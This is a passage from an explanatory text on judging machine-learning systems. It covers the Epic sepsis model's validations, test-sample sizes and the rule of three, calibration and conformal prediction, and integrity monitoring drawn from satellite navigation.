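Accuracy improves down the table even as the model misses more faults, so it is a bad guide to where the threshold should be. The plant has to compare costs instead. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches one more fault and adds 400 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than 400 unnecessary checks. It may well cost more if a check takes five minutes and a fault can wreck the machine. This comparison leaves out the effect on the staff, who at 0.3 would get 30 false alarms for every real one and, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn, may make more mistakes as a result.

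### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an *external validation* of the model, a test by outsiders on patients whose data the developers had not used.

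The study covered 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at a score of 6, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or two-thirds. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all stays, 12% of stays with an alarm and 5% of stays without one, so doctors learned little from whether the alarm was raised. By these counts the model's accuracy was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alarm would have scored 93%.

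Epic had reported an *area under the curve*, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The two sides were measuring different things, so Singh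 does not call Epic's analysis wrong.

Results varied at other hospitals, with AUCs in external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). In a comparison of nine hospitals described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

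In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It uses a different learning algorithm and an international clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each trained it locally. The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

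To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Base rate | Score needed | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate, and Oregon's was three times as high. But a smaller share of alarms were real at MetroHealth than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The same score also means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of cases.

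### Why test figures fail in the field

A change in the base rate does not, in principle, affect the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate, and plant staff can correct for the change with the formula above. Other differences between the test and the field change those two rates.

A model's accuracy figure depends partly on the mix of cases it is tested on. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from the barely ill to the dying, which makes them easy to rank, whereas nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings. Similarly, a model that monitors compressors would have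 a higher AUC when tested on a mix of new and badly worn machines than at a plant where all the machines are old and vibrate.

Accuracy figures also depend on equipment and working routines. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they can get one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A supplier's figure for a plant alarm could omit misses in the same way if the sensors took ten minutes to warm up and the supplier left those minutes out of the test.

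The results also depend on what counts as a case. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model against three official definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 and 11.4% of alarms were real at a balanced threshold. Under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, the AUC was higher, at 0.94, but only 6.8% of alarms were real, because fewer patients met that definition. An operator therefore can't infer from a high AUC that an alarm is probably right.

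The share of alarms that are real also depends on how they are counted. Wong and colleagues found that 13% to 26% were real when they counted each hospital visit once and checked whether the patient developed sepsis at any time during it. When they counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was 2% to 4%. The second count is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alarm in the next few hours.

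Finally, a system in use can affect its own test results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, doctors saw the alarms, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Some patients may therefore have been counted as having sepsis because of an alarm. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from the staff. A plant can do the same, which is probably the best way to get figures that apply to its own machines.

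### How much testing a claim needs

A plant that runs such a test will soon find that it has too few faults to estimate sensitivity precisely. The 95% sensitivity in the compressor example comes from only 20 faults in 10,000 days of data. With 19 of those 20 caught, the true sensitivity could easily be as low as 78%.

The calculation is simplest when a test produces no failures at all. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

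(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result, 3/n, the *rule of three*. It is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, which means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The exact formula in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. People who monitor drug safety use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the compressor model had caught all 20 faults, the exact bound on its miss rate would still be 14%.

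A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful outputs from language models. A model that gives a harmful output to one prompt in 1,000 would give none in a test of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand readings taken one second apart on a quiet afternoon amount to little more than a single trial. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), AI agents never broke a certain constraint in 456 runs, but the runs covered only 114 different tasks. The bound is 0.66% if every run is treated as independent, but 2.6% if each task is counted once.

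### Reliability over time

So far the failure rate has been per trial, but people who rely on a machine usually want to know how long it will run without failing. Engineers define *reliability* over time, R(t), as the probability that a system works without failure up to time t under stated conditions. If the system handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p, then

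R(t) = (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−Kpt)

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used this formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to connect errors per input with failures over time. Software does not wear out, but its inputs vary unpredictably, and some expose a flaw. If the compressor model takes a reading every second and gets one in a million wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 8% in a day and 93% in 30 days.

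Aircraft controls have to meet a far stricter standard, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. They extrapolated from the bug records of a real program and found that the last bug that needed removing would take some 340,000 years to appear.

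Systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per input to test would need 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems qualify, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check whether every answer was right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach much the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for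 a billion hours. Anyone who believes the billion-hour claim after a short test must have mostly believed it already, and needs to justify that belief with other evidence, such as experience with similar products.

Computers have since become fast enough to simulate long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits on what testing can prove, but they point out that other doubts then become the main limit, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. They also deny ever having set one numerical limit for all systems. How much a test can prove depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

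Mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing a program needs. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails on fewer than one input in a billion takes three billion test runs without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proposes proving the program correct on as many inputs as possible and testing only on the rest. If the unproved inputs make up one in a million of those that occur in use, the program can fail on up to one in 1,000 of them and still meet the target, so 3,000 failure-free runs on such inputs are enough. But a proof needs an exact definition of a correct output, which engineers can write for "shut down if pressure exceeds 90 bar" but hardly for "warn if the bearing is worn".

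The compressor alarm only gives advice and is wrong on one day in 50. It is far from these limits, and a year of records can show roughly how good it is. The limits matter more for systems that act on their own. If the supplier of such a system claims one failure in a billion hours, its users should ask what evidence besides testing supports the claim.

### What a performance statement should contain

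A useful statement about the compressor model might read as follows:

During 2025 the model ran silently on 28 compressors of this type, all at steady load, so the data contain no start-ups. Over 10,000 machine-days, technicians confirmed 20 faults. With the threshold at 0.5, the model raised an alarm for 19 of them. It also raised 200 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms were real. Because there were so few faults, the true sensitivity could be as low as 78%.

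The accuracy statement gives the metric, the machines and conditions of the test, both types of error, the uncertainty and the date. It also gives the number of faults, so a plant where faults are more common can work out its own predictive value. The operator can see that the figures do not cover start-ups, and that she should expect about ten false alarms for each real one. The date matters because the supplier may have updated the model since the test, or the plant may have changed how it runs its machines.

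A developer can put such a statement in a *model card*, a short document published with the model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019. It has headings for the model's intended use, its training and test data, the metrics, the results for different groups and conditions, and known limitations. The format does not guarantee good contents. Epic's sepsis model also came with an information sheet, but hospitals could not have worked out from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 how many of the model's alarms would be real.

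## How can a system state its confidence in one output?

The compressor supplier's figure of 9% covers all the model's alarms together, but each alarm also has its own score, which an operator would like to read as the chance of a fault. Suppose a second plant runs the same model on older machines that fail more often, and 10 of the 50 alarms it recorded with scores near 0.80 were real. If the score were a probability, about 40 would have been real, so an operator there who reads 0.80 as 80% overestimates the chance of a fault fourfold.

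Training fits the score only to the outcomes in the training records, so the score may not match the probability of a fault at a particular plant. If half of those records were faults, a score of 0.80 means the reading that produced it is four times as common before a fault as in normal running. At a plant with 16 normal records for every faulty one, the same reading gives odds of a fault of 4 to 16, which is a probability of 20%.

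Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a large neural network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, training can still improve the fit by making the scores more extreme. This makes the network more confident than its accuracy on new cases justifies.

### Measuring calibration

In a calibrated model, confidence matches the observed frequency at every level p:

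P(output correct | confidence = p) = p

To check this, analysts sort past outputs into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that were correct. For 200 alarms at the second plant, the result might be:

| Score band | Alarms | Average score | Real faults | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 10 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 10 | 20% | 0.60 |
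| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 30 | 60% | 0.35 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie far below it, so the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each point is based on, and points based on few cases are uncertain. With 10 real faults in 50 alarms, the true share could be from about 10% to 34%.

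*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over the bands, where nₘ is the number of cases in band m, accₘ is the share correct, confₘ is the average confidence, and n is the total number of cases. For the table, the ECE is (100 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.35) / 200 = 0.49, an average gap of 49 percentage points. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE of 4% to 10% before any correction. On one set of photographs, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% and an older five-layer network had one of 4.9%, although the 110-layer network was more accurate.

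*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bands and is sensitive to small test sets. ECE can also be low even when one band has a large gap, so Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap, 0.60 here, when the risks are high.

A score can also have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gave every alarm a score of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero at this plant, because 50 of the 200 alarms were real, but operators couldn't use it to tell which alarms were more likely to be real. The *Brier score* also reflects how well the probabilities separate real alarms from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0, so lower is better. The constant 0.25 gets a Brier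 score of 0.19, while probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for the three bands get 0.145.

### Correcting the scores

Engineers can often correct the scores without retraining the model. The most popular method is *temperature scaling*. They run the model on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases it did not train on, and record z, the number the model computes just before its final step, for each case. They then divide every z by the same positive number T, the temperature, and compute new scores from the results. They search for the T that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, by minimising the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). The system then divides the z of each new case by that T before computing its score.

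A score of 0.80 comes from a z of 1.39. Dividing z by a temperature of T = 2 gives 0.69, which lowers the score to 0.67. A score of 0.95 falls to 0.81. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. No score crosses 0.5, so decisions at that threshold and their accuracy stay the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with about ten thousand adjustable numbers raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small calibration set.

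Even a single number, the temperature, can be set badly if there is too little data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best temperature is zero, which turns every score into certainty. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 when the set may be too small.

Temperature scaling cannot repair the scores at the second plant, because no temperature takes 0.80 below 0.50. *Platt scaling* can, because it adds an offset:

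new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

With a = 1 and b = −ln 16 = −2.77, the offset corrects for the 16 normal records per faulty one. Scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.09, 0.20 and 0.54, close to the recorded 10%, 20% and 60%, and the ECE falls from 0.49 to about 0.02. *Histogram binning*, which is simpler still, replaces each score with the share of real faults in its band, so the operator would see 20% for a score of 0.80. With either method, the plant must also convert the alarm threshold. The offset turns the old threshold of 0.5 into 0.06. If the plant left it at 0.5, at least 150 of the 200 alarms would disappear, including 20 real ones.

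### When a calibrated score misleads

Calibration holds on average over all the cases with the same score. Of the 50 alarms near 0.80, perhaps 25 came during start-up and were all false, while 10 of the other 25, at steady load, were real. The corrected score of 20% is then right for the 50 together, but the share of real alarms was 0% during start-up and 40% at steady load.

Rescaling a model's confidence cannot make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which compares models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities, notes that temperature scaling only redistributes probability. A model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers will remain so after scaling.

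Calibration also fails when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images, fitting the temperature on clear images and then applying it to cloudy ones. For one model, the ECE was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. The second plant would have the same problem if it overhauled its compressors, because a correction fitted to last year's fault rate would overstate the risk.

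Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different scanner or tissue-staining method. For single models, the best way to improve calibration under these changes was to add unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten calibration cases, when fitting the correction to the confidence scores. This often worsened calibration under normal conditions. Models that started from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a broad range of images, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

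*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent vision models tend to be underconfident under normal conditions, so an operator cannot assume that a newer model is overconfident. Changed conditions raise the models' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence.

### Noise and lack of data

When a calibrated system reports a 50% chance of a fault, the reading may resemble several hundred past cases, half of which preceded a fault, or it may be unlike any in the training data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second question. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the world *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack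 of knowledge *epistemic*, and more training data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. If two compressors show the same vibration and temperature and only one fails, the failure looks random based on those two inputs, but an oil-pressure sensor might explain it. An operator facing epistemic uncertainty has good reason to look for evidence outside the model, but one facing aleatoric uncertainty may have to act on the odds unless she can find a new kind of measurement.

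A single confidence score cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and it can be high even when the model has little basis for its prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that an image classifier wrongly labelled "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task. In the usual version, developers train the same network several times from different random starting values. Where there are plenty of training data, the data pull all the networks towards similar answers. Elsewhere, the answers depend more on the starting values and tend to differ. Suppose five networks score two compressors:

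| Compressor | Scores from the five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.53, 0.55, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.80 |

The averages are equal, but the scores for B differ from one another, which suggests that the training data provide little information about readings like B's. Averaging also tends to improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models under changed conditions, especially when engineers corrected each model's scores before averaging.

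*Bayesian methods* use probability theory to get a similar spread. They assign a probability to every possible setting of the model's parameters, then raise or lower it according to how well that setting explains the training data. They average over all the settings to make a prediction, and the spread of the settings' predictions measures the epistemic uncertainty. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so developers approximate it. One approximation, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the same network many times with different units switched off at random.

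The spread does not reveal errors that all the models share. For example, five networks trained on the same incomplete repair logs can agree that a faulty machine is healthy. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, using artificial outcomes so that the right answer could be calculated. Most methods measured the spread among plausible explanations of the data but missed the model's bias.

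Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such unmeasured bias makes common methods overstate noise and understate lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). In very large models, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty can vanish, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026). A narrow spread is therefore only weak evidence that the output is right, though a wide one is still a good reason for caution.

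### Intervals with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction, and it works even if the model's own confidence is useless. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, can be done by hand. Suppose a second model predicts how many hours a compressor will run before it fails, and the plant's operators want an interval that contains the true figure 90% of the time.

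1. The engineers set aside 99 past failures that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, they calculate the absolute error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual hours, ignoring the sign.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. If that error is 14 hours, the system reports every new prediction plus or minus 14 hours. A prediction of 60 hours becomes 46 to 74 hours.

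With n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the rank to take is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The method works because the new case makes 100 cases in all, and its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general guarantee:

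1 − α ≤ P(true value lies in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

With 99 cases, that is between 90% and 91%. The upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. A poor model also meets the guarantee, but its intervals may be too wide to be useful.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the 100 cases would be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from unchanged conditions satisfy this. If the new compressor is a different type, or the plant has changed its maintenance, the error for the new compressor may be larger than the old ones and the guarantee no longer applies. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of the method that give more weight to recent cases or to cases resembling the new conditions. These versions require some knowledge of how conditions have changed, and the weighting makes the result rely mainly on fewer cases.

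The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the plant might have collected. With one particular set of 99 failures, the long-run share could well be 86% or 94%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps the share between 88% and 92%, but few plants have seen that many compressor failures. Because the rank cannot exceed the number of cases, a 90% interval needs at least 9 past failures and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

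More seriously, the guarantee does not hold separately for each kind of case. If 90% of failures happen at steady load and 10% during start-up, the interval could contain every steady-load failure and miss every start-up failure, and still be right 90% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every kind of case without further assumptions. The engineers can run the procedure separately for a few groups chosen in advance. But if only 10 of the 99 failures happened during start-up, the rank for that group is 10, so its interval depends entirely on the largest of those 10 errors.

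An interval of 14 hours for every machine also doesn't show which predictions are more doubtful. To vary the width, the engineers can divide each past error by the ensemble's spread for that case and rank the ratios instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a machine with a spread of 3 hours gets plus or minus 6 hours, and one with a spread of 12 hours gets plus or minus 24. Operators should also know that the 10% of misses may not divide evenly between early and late failures, and could all be early, which is the dangerous direction. If early failures matter most, the engineers can rank the predicted hours minus the actual hours, keeping the sign, and report only a lower limit.

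### Handing doubtful cases to the operator

Once a system has a measure of confidence, its designers can let it *abstain*, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low. A higher confidence threshold reduces errors in the cases the system handles but sends more cases to people.

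Suppose a system sorts 1,000 vibration recordings into healthy and faulty, and would get 50 wrong if it decided them all:

| Confidence needed to decide | Cases the system handles | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 920 | 24 | 2.6% | 80 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 9 | 1.1% | 200 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 |

Like the alarm threshold, the confidence threshold for handing a case to the operator depends on costs. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check by the operator, and the operator is always right, the system should hand over every case with more than a 5% chance of error, so the threshold is 0.95. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, because an overconfident system would keep many cases that it should hand over.

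The operator will also make some errors, because she receives the hard cases. At a threshold of 0.95, the system would have made 41 errors on the 200 cases it hands over. If she gets 10% of them wrong, the total falls from 50 errors to 29. If she gets 20% wrong, it falls only to 49, and she has done 200 checks to prevent one error. Abstention therefore helps most when the operator has information the system lacks, such as the sound of the machine. Abstention also doesn't catch cases where the system is confident but wrong, so designers need a separate check for inputs unlike the training data.

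### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies several of these methods to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, at which point an automatic emergency shutdown stops the refuelling. The researchers want to warn operators early enough so they can prevent this costly shutdown, for instance by turning on ventilation or slowing the flow. Conventional gas-flow simulations take hours, which is too slow for operators who have only minutes to act.

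The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of gas leaks in a 5.8-metre channel. An ensemble of seven small neural networks uses the first ten seconds of readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. The average of their outputs is the estimate, and a wide spread indicates that it may be unreliable. A *Gaussian process* then forecasts the concentration at any point in the space. This Bayesian method assigns probabilities to whole curves instead of parameters, so its intervals typically widen away from the training data. The operator sees maps of the forecast and its uncertainty.

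The researchers modeled the noise with a beta distribution, which, like a concentration, is confined to values between 0 and 1. The usual bell curve gave nearly as accurate forecasts, but its intervals were too narrow and often missed the true concentration in larger leaks. On four tests held out of training, the beta distribution's 95% intervals contained 99.0% of the readings and its 50% intervals contained 88.3%.

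Flehmig and colleagues call this mild over-coverage and consider it acceptable for safety. That seems generous for the 50% intervals, which are far too wide for their label. The 95% intervals are on average 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the 4% limit. Unless they are much narrower at low concentrations, the interval for a forecast near the limit will often include both safe and flammable concentrations. The 14,694 test readings also come from only four leaks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings would.

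The ensemble's average error was 0.052 grams per second, but it severely underestimated leaks above 1.0 gram per second, which were rare in the training data. The Gaussian process treats the estimated rate as exact, so its intervals do not account for this error. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points of concentration with the true leak rate and 2.5 with the estimated rate. The system is therefore most likely to understate the danger when the leak is worst. Flehmig and colleagues want leaks above 1.0 gram per second to trigger manual supervision, but the system may underestimate such a leak and fail to trigger it.

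They advise operators to treat a highly uncertain forecast with caution and to trigger a safety measure rather than wait. They also want operators to help develop such systems or be trained to read the uncertainty. If neither is practical, the system should flag doubtful forecasts. The emergency shutdown stays independent of the AI and works even if the forecast is wrong.

Acting early makes sense here because an explosion would be far worse than unnecessary ventilation. The same advice is harder to follow with the compressor, where an unnecessary stop is expensive. Even on the ship, intervals this wide could prompt operators to act in most leaks. The researchers describe the system as a proof of concept and report no trial with operators.

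## How does an operator learn that an output can no longer be trusted?

An operator cannot rely on a model's confidence to reveal every failure, because a stuck sensor or a corrupted file can make both the output and the confidence unreliable. Satellite navigation for aircraft, where integrity has an exact definition and official limits, has a separate safeguard.

### Integrity in satellite navigation

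A GPS receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites. If a satellite's clock jumps, or the upper atmosphere delays the signals, the position on the pilot's display can be wrong and still look normal. The European system EGNOS uses a network of ground stations to check the GPS signals and broadcasts corrections and error estimates to aircraft.

The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines four quantities for measuring integrity. The *alert limit* is the largest tolerable error for the operation. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. The receiver continually recalculates the *protection level*, an upper bound that the current error has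 only a tiny probability of exceeding, derived from the integrity risk.

In a Category I approach, pilots can descend on instruments to 200 feet, about 60 metres, before they have to see the runway. The international requirements are:

| Requirement | Category I approach |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% of errors) | 16 m horizontally, 4 to 6 m vertically |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically |
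| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Risk of losing the service | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

The six seconds include the time it takes to show the warning. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* gives the split as 5.2 seconds for EGNOS and 0.8 seconds for the display.

Nobody in the cockpit knows the true error, so the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit instead. If the protection level is larger, the pilot must not use the system for that approach. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, give the calculation for the vertical direction:

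vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the vertical error, which the receiver computes from the estimated error of each satellite signal and the satellites' positions. If errors follow a bell curve, one in ten million exceeds 5.33σ, the protection level. *Integrity* (2011), an article in the online encyclopaedia Navipedia, explains that accuracy and integrity requirements use different points on the same error curve. If σ is 3 m, 95% of errors are below 5.9 m and the protection level is 16 m. If σ rises to 7.5 m, the protection level is 40 m, above even the widest vertical alert limit.

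With an alert limit of 35 m, five things can happen:

| True error | Protection level | Status of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 16 m | Available | Correct use |
| 4 m | 40 m | Unavailable | Unnecessary interruption |
| 38 m | 40 m | Unavailable | Flagged error |
| 20 m | 16 m | Available | Misleading information |
| 38 m | 16 m | Available | Hazardously misleading information |

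A pilot can deal with a flagged error of 38 m by breaking off the approach or switching to other instruments. If the same error is not flagged, the display looks the same as in normal operation. The integrity requirement limits how often such errors go unflagged.

The drawback is that pilots sometimes lose a system that was working well enough. In October 2023, solar and geomagnetic activity disturbed the upper atmosphere, and EGNOS became unavailable for some approaches in parts of southern and northern Europe for limited periods. The European Union treats such episodes as a loss of availability, not of integrity. EGNOS also falls short of the requirement on interruptions. Even in the core of Europe, its service commitment is only that the risk of an interruption stays below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, about 12 times the limit. National authorities may still allow approaches that use EGNOS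 if they take extra precautions. EGNOS does meet the integrity requirement, so interruptions seem to be more acceptable in aviation than silent errors.

### How much carries over to machine learning

An alert limit needs an error that can be measured on a scale. For the model that predicts how many hours a compressor will run, a plant could decide that an error above 24 hours is intolerable. A fault alarm is either right or wrong, so the nearest equivalent is a limit on how often it may be wrong without a warning.

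The very small probabilities are harder to carry over to AI systems. Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors, and it would need about ten million of them to support a bound that fails once in ten million times. EGNOS avoids this requirement by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Even there the assumption needs defending, because Roturier and colleagues report that real errors may have fatter tails or an average other than zero. The international expert panel found no general remedy and left each system's designer to justify the system's error estimates. Designers of neural networks have much less to base such a justification on.

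Some of the most direct attempts to transfer the method apply it to camera-based navigation. In *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, Li and Waslander (2019) computed protection levels for drones. On a standard set of recordings, these levels bounded the position error more reliably than the usual bound of three standard deviations. Later work deals with landing aircraft, which is also a use case in EASA's guidance on aviation AI.

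Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellites. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in the camera image and states an uncertainty for each, in pixels.
2. A program finds the position and orientation of the aircraft that best fit the four corners.
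3. From that position, it calculates where the corners of the real runway should appear in the image.
4. It divides each gap between the marked and calculated corners by the uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 2. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it rejects the image.

The corners have eight coordinates and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the network's errors are normally distributed with the stated uncertainties, the probability that the sum exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2). A threshold of 23 therefore gives about one false alarm in 100,000 images.

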